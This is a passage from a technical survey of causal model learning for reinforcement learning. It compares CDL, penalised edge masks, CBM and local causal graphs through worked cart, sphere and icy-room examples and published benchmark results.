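Without the edge, the model predicts that a push will move cart 2 with probability 0.001, wherever cart 1 stands. This is correct on average, but in the one position where a push always works, the model still predicts failure with probability 0.999. An agent using this model to move cart 2 would have no reason to drive up to it first.

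A lower threshold would keep this edge, but it would also admit false edges whose estimated CMI is above zero by chance. CDL estimates the CMI from batches of 32 transitions and keeps a running average over roughly the last 1,000 batches. At a contact rate of 0.001, that average includes only about 32 contacts, even if the agent always pushes. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but the true value would still be 0.011. CDL recovers the edge only if contacts become more common in the data. It encourages this by rewarding the data-gathering agent wherever the full predictor is more accurate than the one restricted to the current parents. A later section covers this kind of purposeful exploration.

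### Charging a price for each edge

The other family of methods learns the mask during training. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if the network for s'ⱼ may use input i and 0 if it may not. Training maximises

E[Σⱼ log p(s'ⱼ | inputs with Mᵢⱼ = 1)] − λ Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ,

where λ is the price of an edge. Gradient descent can't adjust zeros and ones directly, so a typical method learns a probability for each edge and samples masks from these probabilities. An edge becomes more probable if masks that include it score better, and less probable if its benefit doesn't cover its price.

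With perfect predictors, adding an edge when all the other inputs are already present raises the average log-likelihood by exactly the edge's CMI and increases the penalty by λ. The penalty therefore acts much like CDL's threshold, and it deletes rare edges for the same reason. Wang and colleagues count the lack of a penalty to tune as an advantage of CDL, but that seems generous, since CDL's threshold also needs tuning.

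The two approaches can still disagree, because a penalised score compares whole sets of parents. In the cart example, suppose the threshold and the penalty per edge are both 0.3 bits. The test deletes a → y', whose CMI is 0.20, and keeps x → y', whose CMI is 0.32. The penalised score is the information lost plus the penalties for the edges kept, and lower is better. It is 0.90 for all three parents of y', 0.80 for x and y, and 0.74 for y alone, so penalised scoring deletes both edges. This happens because x is less informative about y' when the action is hidden. However, penalised scoring handles redundant components better. If the state includes x, y and the gap between them, a small penalty removes one of the three and keeps two, though which two is arbitrary.

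The penalty is also hard to tune. In the version that Wang and colleagues compared with CDL, a large penalty made predictions of rare events less accurate, while a small one left spurious edges between things that changed constantly. On the robot arm, both errors occurred at the same setting. The learned graph used irrelevant inputs to predict some constantly moving markers, and it omitted the edge from a fixed block to the arm's hand, which the block only occasionally obstructs. Wang and colleagues switched the penalty on only after 750,000 of the 1.8 million training steps, presumably so that the network could learn to use its inputs before the penalty began removing them.

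### Environments with known graphs

To check a learned graph, researchers need environments whose true graph they know. Ke, Didolkar and colleagues built a benchmark of such environments in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent sees small images of blocks on a five-by-five grid. In the physics environment, the agent pushes blocks, and a heavier block can push a lighter one. In the chemistry environment, the agent changes a block's colour, which may also change the colours of blocks downstream of it in a causal graph. The researcher chooses this graph, which can be a chain; a collider, in which a change to one block affects at most one other; or a full graph, in which every earlier block affects every later one.

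Ke and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 1,000 sequences of 100 images each, produced by an agent acting at random. Models with a separate representation for each object outperformed models with a single representation of the whole image. Modular models, which also learn directed interactions between objects, did best on larger graphs, but their scores for predicting ten steps ahead in the physics environment fell from over 90 with three objects to about 50 with five. These scores measure how well the predicted state picks out the true one from a set of alternatives. Chains and full graphs were harder than colliders because in them one action can have a long series of effects.

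In the physics environment, most models predicted fairly well, but agents using them did only slightly better than a random policy, especially with more objects. Ke and colleagues concluded that researchers should test models on tasks as well as on prediction. They did not score causal graphs, because most of the models do not output one. The results therefore don't show that any model found the true causes, though they do suggest that built-in structure helps.

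Wang and colleagues did score graphs. They adapted the chemistry environment so that the agent receives the variables directly instead of images. Ten objects each have a colour and two coordinates, giving 30 components, and the coordinates change at random and affect nothing else. As with the colliding carts, the length of the time step matters. All the colour changes that an action sets off happen within one step, and each object responds to the new colours of its parents. An object with only one parent therefore has no edge from that parent's current colour. In the chain, each object's next colour depends only on its own current colour and the action, so the graph has no edges between objects.

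Their other environment is the simulated robot arm, which has a gripper and a table holding a movable block, a fixed block and a block that drifts at random. Three markers also drift without touching anything. The table below gives the accuracy and recall of CDL and of the penalised method with learned masks. Accuracy is the share of possible edges that a method classified correctly, and recall is the share of true edges that it found.

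| Environment | Accuracy, CDL | Accuracy, learned masks | Recall, CDL | Recall, learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 89.1% |
| Chemical, chain | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| Chemical, full | 99.1% | 97.7% | 91.7% | 79.4% |
| Robot arm | 90.2% | 84.4% | 61.2% | 45.9% |

The 90.2% accuracy on the arm overstates how much of the causal graph CDL recovered. The published figures imply that only about 135 of the 552 possible edges are in the true graph, so an empty graph would already have an accuracy of about 76%. CDL's graph had a structural Hamming distance of 54 from the true graph, compared with 86 for the learned masks, and missed nearly two fifths of the true edges. CDL found only some of the effects of the fixed block and the drifting block on the arm, because the arm rarely touched them.

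Wang and colleagues also used the true graph to tune both methods, which wouldn't be possible in a new environment. They tried many thresholds for each method and reported the one whose graph best matched the true graph, and they chose the penalty by the accuracy of the resulting graph. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a method ranks true edges above false ones, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. On the arm, it was higher for the learned masks (0.893) than for CDL (0.805), so much of CDL's lead there may depend on choosing the threshold well.

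Wang and colleagues next tested whether a sparse graph helps in unfamiliar states. They replaced the coordinates in the chemical environment, or the marker positions around the arm, with values far outside the training range. They then measured how accurately each method predicted the variables that do not depend on the replaced ones. All the methods predicted about equally well in familiar states. In unfamiliar states, dense models, which use every input, lost 60 to 90% of their accuracy in some of the complex environments, while CDL's accuracy barely changed. One of CDL's three runs on the arm got slightly worse because it had wrongly kept an edge from a marker.

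Sparsity alone didn't keep a model accurate in unfamiliar states. Neural Production Systems is sparse because it allows each variable only one parent, which it selects anew at every step. On the collider graph, its accuracy fell from 88.0% in familiar states to 35.7% in unfamiliar ones, while CDL's stayed at 97.3%.

These tests support the claim that removing irrelevant inputs makes a model more robust, but they favoured CDL, because a model with the correct graph can't get worse when only irrelevant variables change. The changes were also extreme. In the chemical environment, the coordinates had a standard deviation of 0.01 in training and up to 1,000 in the test. A dense graph neural network matched CDL at a standard deviation of 100 on the collider graph and at 10 on the other two graphs. But on the arm, the same kind of network did badly at a standard deviation of only 1.

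CDL also has no advantage over a dense model when the true graph is dense. Wang and colleagues tested it on a version of the physics environment with five blocks, where every block affects every other block at some time. Ke and colleagues had described the graph as having edges only from heavier blocks to lighter ones, but Wang and colleagues point out that a lighter block can stop a heavier one at the edge of the grid, and that two lighter blocks together can do so anywhere. CDL correctly learned the full graph, which made it a dense model. The next section explains why this is likely to happen in many environments.

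### Fewest edges or fewest variables

So far, a minimal model has meant one with as few edges as possible. A model can also be minimal by having as few variables as possible. This is called state abstraction, and it lets an agent ignore part of the state altogether.

CDL derives an abstraction from its graph by keeping the controllable variables, which are all the descendants of the action, and any other variables that affect them. For the arm, the controllable variables are the hand, the gripper and the movable block. CDL also keeps the fixed and drifting blocks, because they can obstruct the controllable ones, and drops the markers. Agents using this abstraction learned to lift and stack blocks faster than agents with dense models. The advantage was smaller on easier tasks, such as moving the hand to a point.

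CDL's abstraction doesn't depend on the reward, so an agent can use it for many tasks. But a particular task may need fewer variables, or different ones. Suppose that a clock hangs beside the two carts. The minimal graph has six edges, the original five and one from the clock to its own next value, and it stays the same for every task. The variables that the agent needs do change:

| Reward for | CDL keeps | The task needs |
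|---|---|---|
| cart 1 at cell 9 | x, y | x |
| cart 2 at cell 12 | x, y | x, y |
| cart 1 at cell 9 at noon | x, y | x, clock |

In the first task, CDL keeps a variable that the agent doesn't need, and in the third it drops one that the agent needs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that CDL can drop needed variables, but they expect few rewards to depend on things that the agent can neither control nor run into. Their 2024 paper gives the counterexample of a traffic light, which a self-driving car can't affect but has to obey.

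The last column of the table lists the variables that affect the reward, directly or through other variables. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, prove that these ancestors of the reward are enough. Their proof uses bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. For a robot that washes dishes, two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper are bisimilar. An agent can treat bisimilar states as one without losing any reward.

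The direct causes of the reward would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues give the example of CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but the agent also needs the velocities of the cart and pole to predict future rewards. Similarly, the reward in the second task above depends only on y, but an agent that ignored x wouldn't know when a push would work.

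An abstraction can sometimes be smaller than the set of the reward's ancestors, although Wang and colleagues describe the ancestors as minimal. The ancestors are whole variables, while a bisimulation can also merge different values of the same variable. For example, if cart 1 earned a reward in every even-numbered cell, the agent would need to know only whether x is even.

### Finding the reward's ancestors from several environments

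Zhang and colleagues study families of environments that share the same underlying states, transitions and rewards but produce different observations, as when the lighting changes in a robot's workshop. They call such a family a block MDP and assume that each observation determines the underlying state. To find the causes of the reward, they use invariant causal prediction, an earlier method of searching for variables whose relationship to an outcome is the same in every environment.

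For example, suppose cart 1 earns a reward at cell 9, and in one environment a lamp is on exactly when the cart is there. The lamp and the position then predict the reward equally well, so CDL's test would find each useless given the other and delete both edges. In a second environment, the lamp switches on and off at random. The lamp's relationship to the reward changes between environments while the position's stays the same, so the method keeps the position and drops the lamp.

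For linear relationships, Zhang and colleagues apply this test repeatedly, first to find the causes of the reward and then the causes of those causes. For nonlinear ones, they train a network to find a representation that lets the same predictor work in every training environment. The linear method finds the right variables with high probability if the environments differ in suitable ways. Each environment must correspond to an intervention on a single observed variable, and a variable that behaves the same way in all of them may be impossible to rule out.

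They also bound the harm that an imperfect model can do. Let J_R be the largest error in the predicted reward and J_D the largest error in the predicted distribution of next states, measured over all states and actions. Let L limit how quickly a policy's value can change from one state to a similar one. The error in the predicted value of the policy is then at most

(J_R + γLJ_D) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, L = 1 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.19. The bound depends on the largest errors, so a missing edge can raise it a lot even if that edge rarely has an effect. The cart model without the edge from x to y' has an average error of only 0.011 bits, but its error in the contact state is close to the maximum. A small average prediction error therefore guarantees little about the quality of a plan.

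### Causal Bisimulation Modeling

Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), the method in the 2024 paper, needs only one environment. It learns the transition graph once, reuses it for every task, and learns which variables affect the reward in each new task. The agent in the table above would not have to relearn how the carts move when its goal changes from moving cart 1 to cart 2.

CBM learns the transition graph by testing edges, as CDL does, but it uses a different kind of predictor. CDL's networks directly output a distribution for the next value, and such networks tend to smooth over sudden changes, such as when a gripper first touches a block. CBM instead uses an implicit model, which scores each candidate for the next value and predicts the one with the highest score. CBM trains this model to pick the true next value from among 512 false ones.

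To estimate the CMI, CBM trains one scoring function, g, with all the inputs and another, ψ, with sᵢ hidden. After ideal training, g equals log p(s'ⱼ | s, a) − log p(s'ⱼ), up to a constant that does not depend on s'ⱼ, and ψ equals the same expression without sᵢ. Subtracting ψ from g cancels log p(s'ⱼ) and leaves the log ratio in the definition of the CMI, again up to a constant. An earlier method trained a third function to learn this difference directly, but Wang and colleagues found that it overestimated the CMI. They also penalise scores with very sharp peaks, because a random sample of candidates may miss the peak. For example, if an object almost always stays where it is, only values very close to its current position get a high score.

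For each new task, CBM trains a reward predictor with masked inputs and tests every variable in the same way. It then follows the transition graph backwards from the variables that affect the reward to find all their ancestors. The agent's policy receives only these variables, with the others set to zero. CBM repeats the reward tests as the agent gathers experience. If the set of variables changes, it resets the policy and retrains it on the stored data.

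Wang and colleagues tested CBM on simulated robot arms and two walking and running tasks. They added 40 distracting variables to each environment, and half of these responded to the agent's actions. Those were hard for CDL to handle because it keeps every variable the agent can control. The table below compares the implicit models with ordinary networks like CDL's on the robot arm tasks. Abstraction accuracy is the share of variables that a method correctly kept or dropped.

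| Measure | Ordinary networks | Implicit models |
|---|---|---|
| Graph accuracy, blocks | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Abstraction accuracy, picking up a block | 53.2% | 95.7% |
| Abstraction accuracy, stacking blocks | 59.6% | 95.7% |
| Graph accuracy, tool use | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Abstraction accuracy, tool use | 80.0% | 98.8% |

A gain of three percentage points in graph accuracy made a difference of 42 points in the abstraction for picking up a block. This is possible because errors spread when a method looks for ancestors. A single false edge into a relevant variable brings in another variable, then everything that affects that one. In the cart example, a false edge from y to x' would add cart 2 to a task that involves only cart 1. A missing edge from x to y' would do more harm, because it would remove cart 1 from the task of moving cart 2. A method that seeks the fewest variables therefore still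 needs the right edges. (For these abstraction scores, Wang and colleagues gave both kinds of model the true causes of the reward, so the figures leave out any errors in finding them.)

CBM learned the tasks at least as fast as the methods it was compared with. On three of the five tasks, it came close to an agent that had the correct abstraction from the start. In the hardest task, an agent has to use an L-shaped tool to pull a block closer, then pick up the block and put it in a container. After 40,000 episodes, an agent without any abstraction had learned only to grasp the tool, while CBM learned much faster. CBM's policies also kept working when the irrelevant variables took unfamiliar values, whereas CDL's got worse.

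Implicit models have drawbacks too. At its most accurate setting, CBM scores 8,192 candidates for each prediction and took 163 seconds on a test that took ordinary networks 6 seconds. With 2,048 candidates, it took 48 seconds and still predicted more accurately than the ordinary networks. The implicit models also tended to miss real edges that rarely mattered, while the ordinary networks tended to add false ones. CBM also needs a state that is already split into variables. The invariance method of Zhang and colleagues can start from images, but it needs several environments.

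### Later work and use outside simulation

Newer methods still use environment-level graphs. DECHRL, the 2026 method for delayed effects described in the previous section, fits one for each lag. *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026), the doctoral thesis of CDL's first author, extends the theorem about edges to rewards, so the same kind of test can find the parents of a component and the causes of a reward. The thesis also states explicitly that the split into components must be given in advance. Its later chapters move from a single graph for the environment to dependencies that hold only at particular moments and to finding the components in images and video.

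Wang and colleagues evaluated both CDL and CBM entirely in simulation. The thesis does use real-world data to test FLAM, a method that infers a separate hidden action for each moving thing in a video. That test measures how well FLAM predicts recordings, not whether a robot can plan with a causal graph it learned by itself. A physical robot would need a perception system that represents each object as a separate variable, and enough contacts to find the rare edges. At one push every ten seconds, an arm that makes contact once in 1,000 pushes would take about twelve days to record 100 contacts.

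## What minimality means at a single time step

A correct environment-level graph has an edge wherever one component can affect another, even if it does so in only one step out of a thousand. The graph can therefore be minimal for the environment and still contain many edges that are irrelevant to most steps. Describing each step with as few edges as possible requires a graph that changes with the state.

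### The box of colliding spheres

Luczkow's example is a closed box in which identical spheres bounce around. A sphere's own position and velocity are enough to predict where it goes during a step, unless it hits another sphere, in which case the other sphere's state is also needed. Over a long enough run every pair collides, so the environment-level graph has an edge from every sphere to every sphere, including itself. With the 15 spheres used in most of Luczkow's experiments, that makes 225 edges. A step without collisions needs only 15, one from each sphere to its own next state, and a single collision adds two. Luczkow calls this the time-variance problem.

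More data would not remove the extra edges, because all 225 are real. Some methods in the previous section delete edges for being rare, but doing that here would produce a smaller graph that can't predict collisions. Restarting the box many times and learning a graph for a single step, such as step 40, doesn't help either, because different spheres collide at that step in each run.

The problem is common. Luczkow expects full or nearly full graphs in most physics-based environments, and notes that even in the video game Pong the ball and a paddle affect each other only when they are about to collide. Similarly, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, note that any two vehicles in traffic can influence each other if they come close enough. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, conclude that a causal model of the whole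 environment rarely has an advantage over one that treats the state as a single block. This conclusion is too pessimistic for environments with parts that never interact, such as the drifting markers around the robot arm in the previous section.

### Local representations

Luczkow's solution is to have one function choose a graph for the current step and another make predictions with it. For an MDP whose state has k components, a local representation is a pair of functions

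g : S × A → Bipartite(k, k)

f : Bipartite(k, k) × S × A → D(S),

where Bipartite(k, k) is the set of graphs with edges from the k current components to the k next ones, and D(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. The pair has to meet two conditions:

- T(s, a) = f(g(s, a), s, a), so the predictions are correct;
- if vⱼ is not a parent of vᵢ in g(s, a), then the component function fᵢ(g(s, a), s, a) is constant in vⱼ.

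The second condition makes sense only if the graph stays fixed while vⱼ varies, because changing vⱼ can also change g(s, a). A time-series SCM is the special case in which g outputs the same graph for every state and action.

These conditions permit superfluous edges, so Luczkow also requires a local representation to be covering. For a graph G that g outputs, let (S', A') be its preimage, meaning all the states and actions for which g outputs G. The representation is covering if, on this preimage, fᵢ(G, ·, ·) is non-constant in every parent of vᵢ. A covering representation can still have large graphs. For example, if g always outputs the full graph for the box of spheres, the preimage is the whole environment, where every edge matters at some point.

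Luczkow therefore orders the covering representations. One representation is below another, written l ≤ l', if g(s, a) ⊂ g'(s, a) for every s and a, where ⊂ allows equality. Its graph is then contained in the other's at every possible step. A minimal local representation is a covering one with no other covering representation below it. The order is partial. If one representation has fewer edges in some states and another has fewer edges in other states, neither is below the other, and both may be minimal.

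With these definitions Luczkow states the thesis's main theorem:

There exist MDPs where the only minimal time-series SCM is fully connected, but the minimal local representation is not.

The proof is a single sentence citing the box of spheres. The rules of rigid-body motion give sparse graphs for individual steps, while a time-series SCM for the same box has to be fully connected. This is convincing, but it doesn't show that the graphs from the rules of motion are minimal, or even that a minimal representation exists when there are infinitely many states. It also refers to "the" minimal local representation, although the order allows several.

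A later example in the thesis avoids most of these difficulties, although Luczkow doesn't use it for this purpose. Each component's next value is the sum of its parents. Under one action, every component is a parent of every other, so the environment-level graph is full. Other actions break some of these connections. Letting g output the sparser graph for each of those actions gives a covering representation below the full one, since every state remains possible under every action. If there are finitely many states (the sums could wrap around like hours on a clock), there are finitely many representations, so a minimal one must exist below the full one. This version of the argument is original to this report. Either way, the theorem establishes only that a sparser representation exists, not whether an agent can learn it.

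### Restricting a model to a region

Luczkow's definitions start with g, which determines the regions where each graph applies, whereas Pitis and colleagues start with a region L of states and actions. Their local causal model keeps the structural equations of the SCM for the whole environment but restricts the inputs to values that occur in L. It also conditions the distributions of the variables and the noise on being in L. If an equation no longer depends on one of its inputs, the edge from that input is removed. In their example of a robot with two arms, the environment-level graph connects everything because the arms can touch, but in the region where the arms are far apart, the local graph splits into one part for each arm.

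Pitis and colleagues decide which edges exist using a rule they call structural minimality. Under this rule, vⱼ is a parent of vᵢ if and only if, for some values of the noise and all the other variables, changing vⱼ alone changes vᵢ. A smaller region contains fewer such changes, so shrinking a region can remove edges but never add them. A variable that is constant throughout a region therefore has no outgoing edges there.

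A local model also works for what-if questions, as long as both the actual state and the imagined one lie in its region. Suppose cart 1 is at cell 2 and cart 2 is at cell 7. A local model for separated carts can predict what a push would have done if cart 1 had been at cell 3. If cart 1 had been at cell 6, next to cart 2, the model would wrongly predict that cart 2 stays put.

The underlying idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. It appears in a paper from 1996, Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, which its authors later posted online. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph with a probability table for each variable given its parents. The missing edges in such a network represent independences that hold for all values of the variables. Boutilier and colleagues define independence in a context c, which is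 an assignment of values to some of the variables. X and Y are contextually independent given Z and c if

P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c) whenever P(Y, Z, c) > 0.

In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, X has three parents U, V and W, each either true or false. An ordinary table needs eight distributions for X. But if U is true, V and W make no difference, so one distribution covers that case and four cover the rest, five in total. Boutilier and colleagues call the edges from V and W vacuous in the context where U is true. Deleting them gives a smaller graph for that context, and d-separation in this graph yields only independences that hold there.

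Contact between the carts is not a context in this strict sense, because it is a relation between two variables, and nine different pairs of positions satisfy it. Boutilier and colleagues mention tables split by arbitrary logical conditions, but they mostly work with decision trees, which test one variable at a time. Local causal models allow any region and also work with continuous variables.

### Two rooms, one of them icy

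Two regions with the same local graph cannot always be treated as one. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of which has an icy floor. Within each room, the condition of the floor is constant, so it has no edge to anything that moves. Across both rooms, the condition varies and affects movement, so the graph of the combined region needs that edge.

Suppose a push slides a box one cell in a room with a dry floor and three cells in a room with an icy floor. In each room, the graph has edges from the push and the box's current position to its next position. But no single equation with only those two inputs is right in both rooms, so a model of both needs an extra edge from the floor type to the box's next position.

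Pitis and colleagues therefore add a condition for merging regions. They prove that two groups of variables are independent in the union of two regions if and only if they are independent in each region and follow the same structural equations in both. They need this result because their method recombines pieces of different transitions into new training data.

The icy room also shows a limitation of Luczkow's definition, which is that g passes f only a graph. If g outputs the same graph in both rooms, f can't distinguish them without using the floor as an input, which that graph doesn't allow. Adding the edge from the floor in both rooms solves the problem but loses the benefit of leaving it out. Passing f a label for the region along with the graph would also solve it.

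### Counting edges for the two carts

For the carts, the natural regions are the positions where they are apart and those where they are in contact. When they are apart, y' = y. When they are in contact, y' = y + a(1 + u), which doesn't include x because the region already implies that cart 1 is next to cart 2.

| Region | Starting positions | Parents of x' | Parents of y' | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
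| Whole environment | 45 | x, a | x, y, a | 5 |
| Apart | 36 | x, a | y | 3 |
| In contact | 9 | x, a | y, a | 4 |

The local graphs have an average of (36 × 3 + 9 × 4)/45 = 3.2 edges over the 45 starting positions, compared with 5 for the environment-level graph. The edge from x to y' doesn't appear in either local graph because the position of cart 1 affects cart 2 only by determining which region the carts are in.

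This count includes the action as a node, but Luczkow's graphs do not. Without the action node, both regions would have the same graph, with one edge from x to x' and one from y to y', but different equations, as in the icy room example.

The saving grows with the number of objects, as in the spheres example, but it can also be substantial in small environments. For *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) built a simulated robot-arm task in which a ball and a box attract each other only if both are magnetic. Whenever at least one of them is not, the environment-level graph contains six unnecessary edges.

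### When one variable can stand in for another

The four edges counted for contact hide a choice. In contact, x = y − 1, so the equation for cart 2 can also be written as

y' = x + 1 + a(1 + u).

The parents of y' could therefore be y and a, or x and a. The two pairs predict y' equally well, and removing a variable from either pair makes the predictions worse. The same is true of x', which equals y − 1 + a. This gives four graphs with four edges each. Hwang and colleagues, like Lei and colleagues, define a local graph as part of the environment-level graph, which rules out an edge from y to x'. But the environment-level graph contains edges to y' from both x and y, so two candidates remain.

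A test that varies one variable while holding the others fixed does worse than choosing arbitrarily. If the carts are in contact and cart 2 is at cell 5, cart 1 must be at cell 4, so there is no second position to compare and the test finds no effect of x. When x is held fixed, the test finds no effect of y for the same reason. This leaves only the two edges from the action, and a model with this graph can't predict where either cart will be. If the agent does nothing, the model can predict only that cart 2 is equally likely to be in any of nine cells.

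This analysis is original to this report, but it applies directly to the published definitions. Pitis and colleagues say that the structurally minimal graph is unique, but their rule requires changing one variable with the rest fixed, which is never possible in the contact region. Luczkow's definition has a similar problem. If "non-constant in y" means that changing y alone changes the output, no covering representation can give the contact region its own graph with an edge from y to y'.

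The definition of causal minimality from the background section avoids the problem because it removes an edge only if the remaining parents are still sufficient. Starting with x, y and a as parents of y', we can remove x or y but not both. A penalty on edges has the same effect, as it did when the state also listed the gap between the carts. Neither approach determines whether x or y is the right parent, but data from outside the region can help. When the carts are apart, y' = y. If we also choose y as the parent when they are in contact, cart 2 follows a rule in which it starts from its own position and sometimes gets a push.

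The grid makes exact stand-ins like this possible. For spheres in continuous space, many arrangements lead to a collision within a given step, so one sphere can move slightly while the other stays fixed. But with shorter steps, the spheres must start closer together to collide, which leaves less room for such changes. Very short steps, which make the graphs sparsest, therefore also make it harder to tell one sphere's influence from the other's.

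### Has the dependence only moved into g?

Local graphs may seem not to simplify the model, because g takes both x and y as inputs to determine whether the carts are in contact. Cart 2's next position therefore still depends on cart 1, through g rather than an edge. Combining g and f into one function restores the environment-level graph.

This is correct, and the objection applies to Luczkow's definition even more broadly than the carts suggest. Consider a single component v that can be 0, 1 or 2 and never changes, so v' = v. Let g output no edge if v = 0 and an edge from v to v' otherwise. Then f can predict 0 when it receives the empty graph and copy v when it receives the edge. This is a valid covering representation, and it is below the one that always includes the edge. Because f can infer v = 0 from the empty graph, the definition makes that graph minimal at v = 0, even though v determines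 v' there as it does everywhere else.

If f also receives a label for the region, as suggested for the icy room, counting edges becomes even less reliable. Suppose a coin toss chooses the action, and we split the cart data by action instead of by contact. When the agent does nothing, two edges are enough. When it drives cart 1 forward, x' depends on x, and y' depends on x and y, so there are three edges. The average is 2.5 edges, fewer than the 3.2 for the split by contact. We could even make each of the 90 combinations of positions and action a separate region. Every variable would then be constant within each region, so no graph would have any edges, and the causal model would just be a lookup table with 90 entries.

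Pitis and colleagues limit such splitting for continuous states by requiring the region to be a neighbourhood of the current state and action, meaning that it contains every point within some small distance of them. In a grid world, a neighbourhood can be a single cell, so the requirement rules out very little.

The best reply to the objection is that the complexity of g counts too, so local graphs are worthwhile only if g and f together are simpler than a single model. This reply is the reference's own, though the tables of Boutilier and colleagues already work this way. Their decision tree still has to test U, so U remains a parent of X, but the tree needs only five distributions instead of eight. For the carts, an environment-level table for y' needs 90 rows. Splitting by contact reduces this to 8 rows when the carts are apart and 18 when they are in contact. Even if g stores a separate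 yes or no for each of the 45 positions, the total is 71 entries, and a single comparison of x and y could replace those 45. For 15 spheres, one rule for detecting a collision serves all 105 pairs. The lookup table with 90 regions fails this test because it moves all the complexity into g.

The split by contact also suits an agent that hasn't yet chosen its action, because the split's graphs show where the action affects cart 2. A graph for a region with only one action can't show what the action changes.

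Hwang and colleagues provide evidence that the division of labour can help in practice. In their version of the chemistry environment described earlier, ten objects affect one another's colours, but when the first object is red, the next colours of the others depend only on the first. They tested models in this situation, with noise corrupting the colours of some of the other objects. With two objects corrupted, a model that used the true environment-level graph predicted the remaining colours with 33.9% accuracy, while a model that learned local graphs reached 66.4%. Guessing gives 20%. Here g needs only the first object's colour to choose the right graph, and that graph keeps the corrupted colours from affecting f's predictions. With six objects corrupted, the gap was smaller, at 42.5% against 49.1%, possibly because a learned g also receives the corrupted colours.

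### What can be identified from data

Hwang and colleagues also prove that data can, in principle, reveal both the local graphs and the regions where they apply. They split the space of states and actions into K groups, each with its own graph G_z, and score the result by

E[log p(s' | s, a, with the graph of the current group) − λ|G_z|],

where |G_z| is the number of edges in that graph and λ is the price of an edge. They make the usual assumptions, including full observation and faithfulness. If λ is small enough, they prove three results:

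- For any given groups, the graphs with the highest score are the true local graphs.
- If the groups are chosen to maximise the score too, the expected number of edges is no higher than for any other way of forming K groups.
- Suppose the environment consists of H separate regions with different graphs, and no smaller part of a region has a different graph from the whole region. If K is at least H, each region is then exactly a union of learned groups, apart from cases with probability zero.

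The expected number of edges is an average over the graphs, weighted by how often each one applies. For the carts, it is 3.2. Lei and colleagues use a similar criterion and look for the fewest expected edges that still allow predictions as accurate as those of a fully connected model. Unlike Luczkow's order, the expected number of edges lets us compare any two sets of graphs, even if each has edges that the other lacks.

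In theory, this kind of score would also ease the problem of rare edges from the previous section, where a penalty of 0.3 bits removed the edge from the action to y'. During contact, the action provides a full bit of information about y', because cart 2 moves exactly when the agent acts. The local score applies the penalty only during contact, so it keeps the edge. This would hold even if contact occurred in only one step in a thousand, because the average benefit and the average penalty would shrink in proportion. An agent would still need enough contacts in its data to find the contact region.

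However, the theorems do not cover the carts. In the contact region, y' is independent of x given y and a, and also independent of y given x and a, so the distribution isn't faithful to any of the candidate graphs. This failure comes from restricting attention to contact, since starting positions vary more freely across the whole environment. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) proves that the environment-level graph is unique, but it also assumes faithfulness.

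The condition that no smaller part of a region has a different graph is also hard to meet. At a single starting position of the carts, which is a small part of its region, x and y are constant, so all their edges disappear. The same happens in any environment with discrete values if enough of them are held fixed. Taken literally, the condition therefore excludes the carts and even the chemistry environment. The requirement that regions have different graphs also excludes the icy room. These objections come from the reference itself.

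The theorems describe the best possible score, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that searching over all ways of forming groups is generally intractable. They train a neural network instead, which the next section describes, but they don't prove that training finds the best groups. The chemistry environment has two regions by design, so two groups should be enough, but training with two was often unstable, with examples switching back and forth between them. Larger numbers of groups worked better.

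*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses local causal graphs to extend identifiability guarantees to a system's hidden parameters and to learned representations, and presents this as the first theoretical result of its kind. The guarantees assume that the mechanisms are sparse, meaning that each variable directly affects only a few others.

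## Learning a causal graph for each time step

In a local representation, g outputs the graph for the current step and f uses that graph to predict the next state. f can be trained directly on the next states in the recorded transitions. The transitions don't include the graphs, so the only feedback for g is whether its graphs help f predict.

In 2020, Luczkow tested whether this feedback is enough. In those experiments, f learned to predict reasonably well, but g learned almost nothing about which particles affected which. Later methods have had more success with the same kind of feedback, mainly by changing the form of g and by delaying the pressure to remove edges until f can use them.

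### Fifteen particles in a box

Luczkow simulated the box of colliding spheres in two dimensions, usually with 15 particles. Each particle has two coordinates and two velocity components, so the state is a list of 60 numbers. The simulator can detect every collision, which gives the true graph at each step. Luczkow used the true graphs to check g but never to train it, because an agent in a new environment wouldn't have them.

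The graph predictor g is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It takes in the whole state and outputs a probability for each possible edge between two different particles. The edge from a particle to its own next state is always present. Fifteen particles have 210 possible edges between them. (The thesis gives the size of g's output as (n − 1)², or 196 for n = 15, which looks like a slip.)

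The state predictor f is a message-passing network. For an edge from particle j to particle i, a small network computes a message mᵢⱼ from the states of both particles. Another small network predicts particle i's next state from its current state and the messages it receives. If there is no edge from j to i, there is no message, so j can't affect the prediction for i. All pairs share the same message network because the particles are identical.

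Luczkow connected g to f in two ways. In the weighted version, every particle sends a message to every other, and g's probabilities pᵢⱼ scale the messages. If f adds the messages up, particle i receives

Σⱼ pᵢⱼmᵢⱼ,

which is the expected total message when each edge occurs with its own probability. A small change in a probability makes a small change in the prediction, so gradient descent can train g and f together. But no edge is truly absent unless its probability is exactly zero. The numbers also don't have to behave like probabilities, since halving every p and doubling every message leaves the predictions unchanged.

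In the sampled version, the program draws an actual graph from g's probabilities, and f uses only the edges in it. Gradient descent can't adjust a random draw directly, so this version uses REINFORCE, a standard method for learning from sampled choices. The loss for g is

ln P(graph) × (error of f with that graph).

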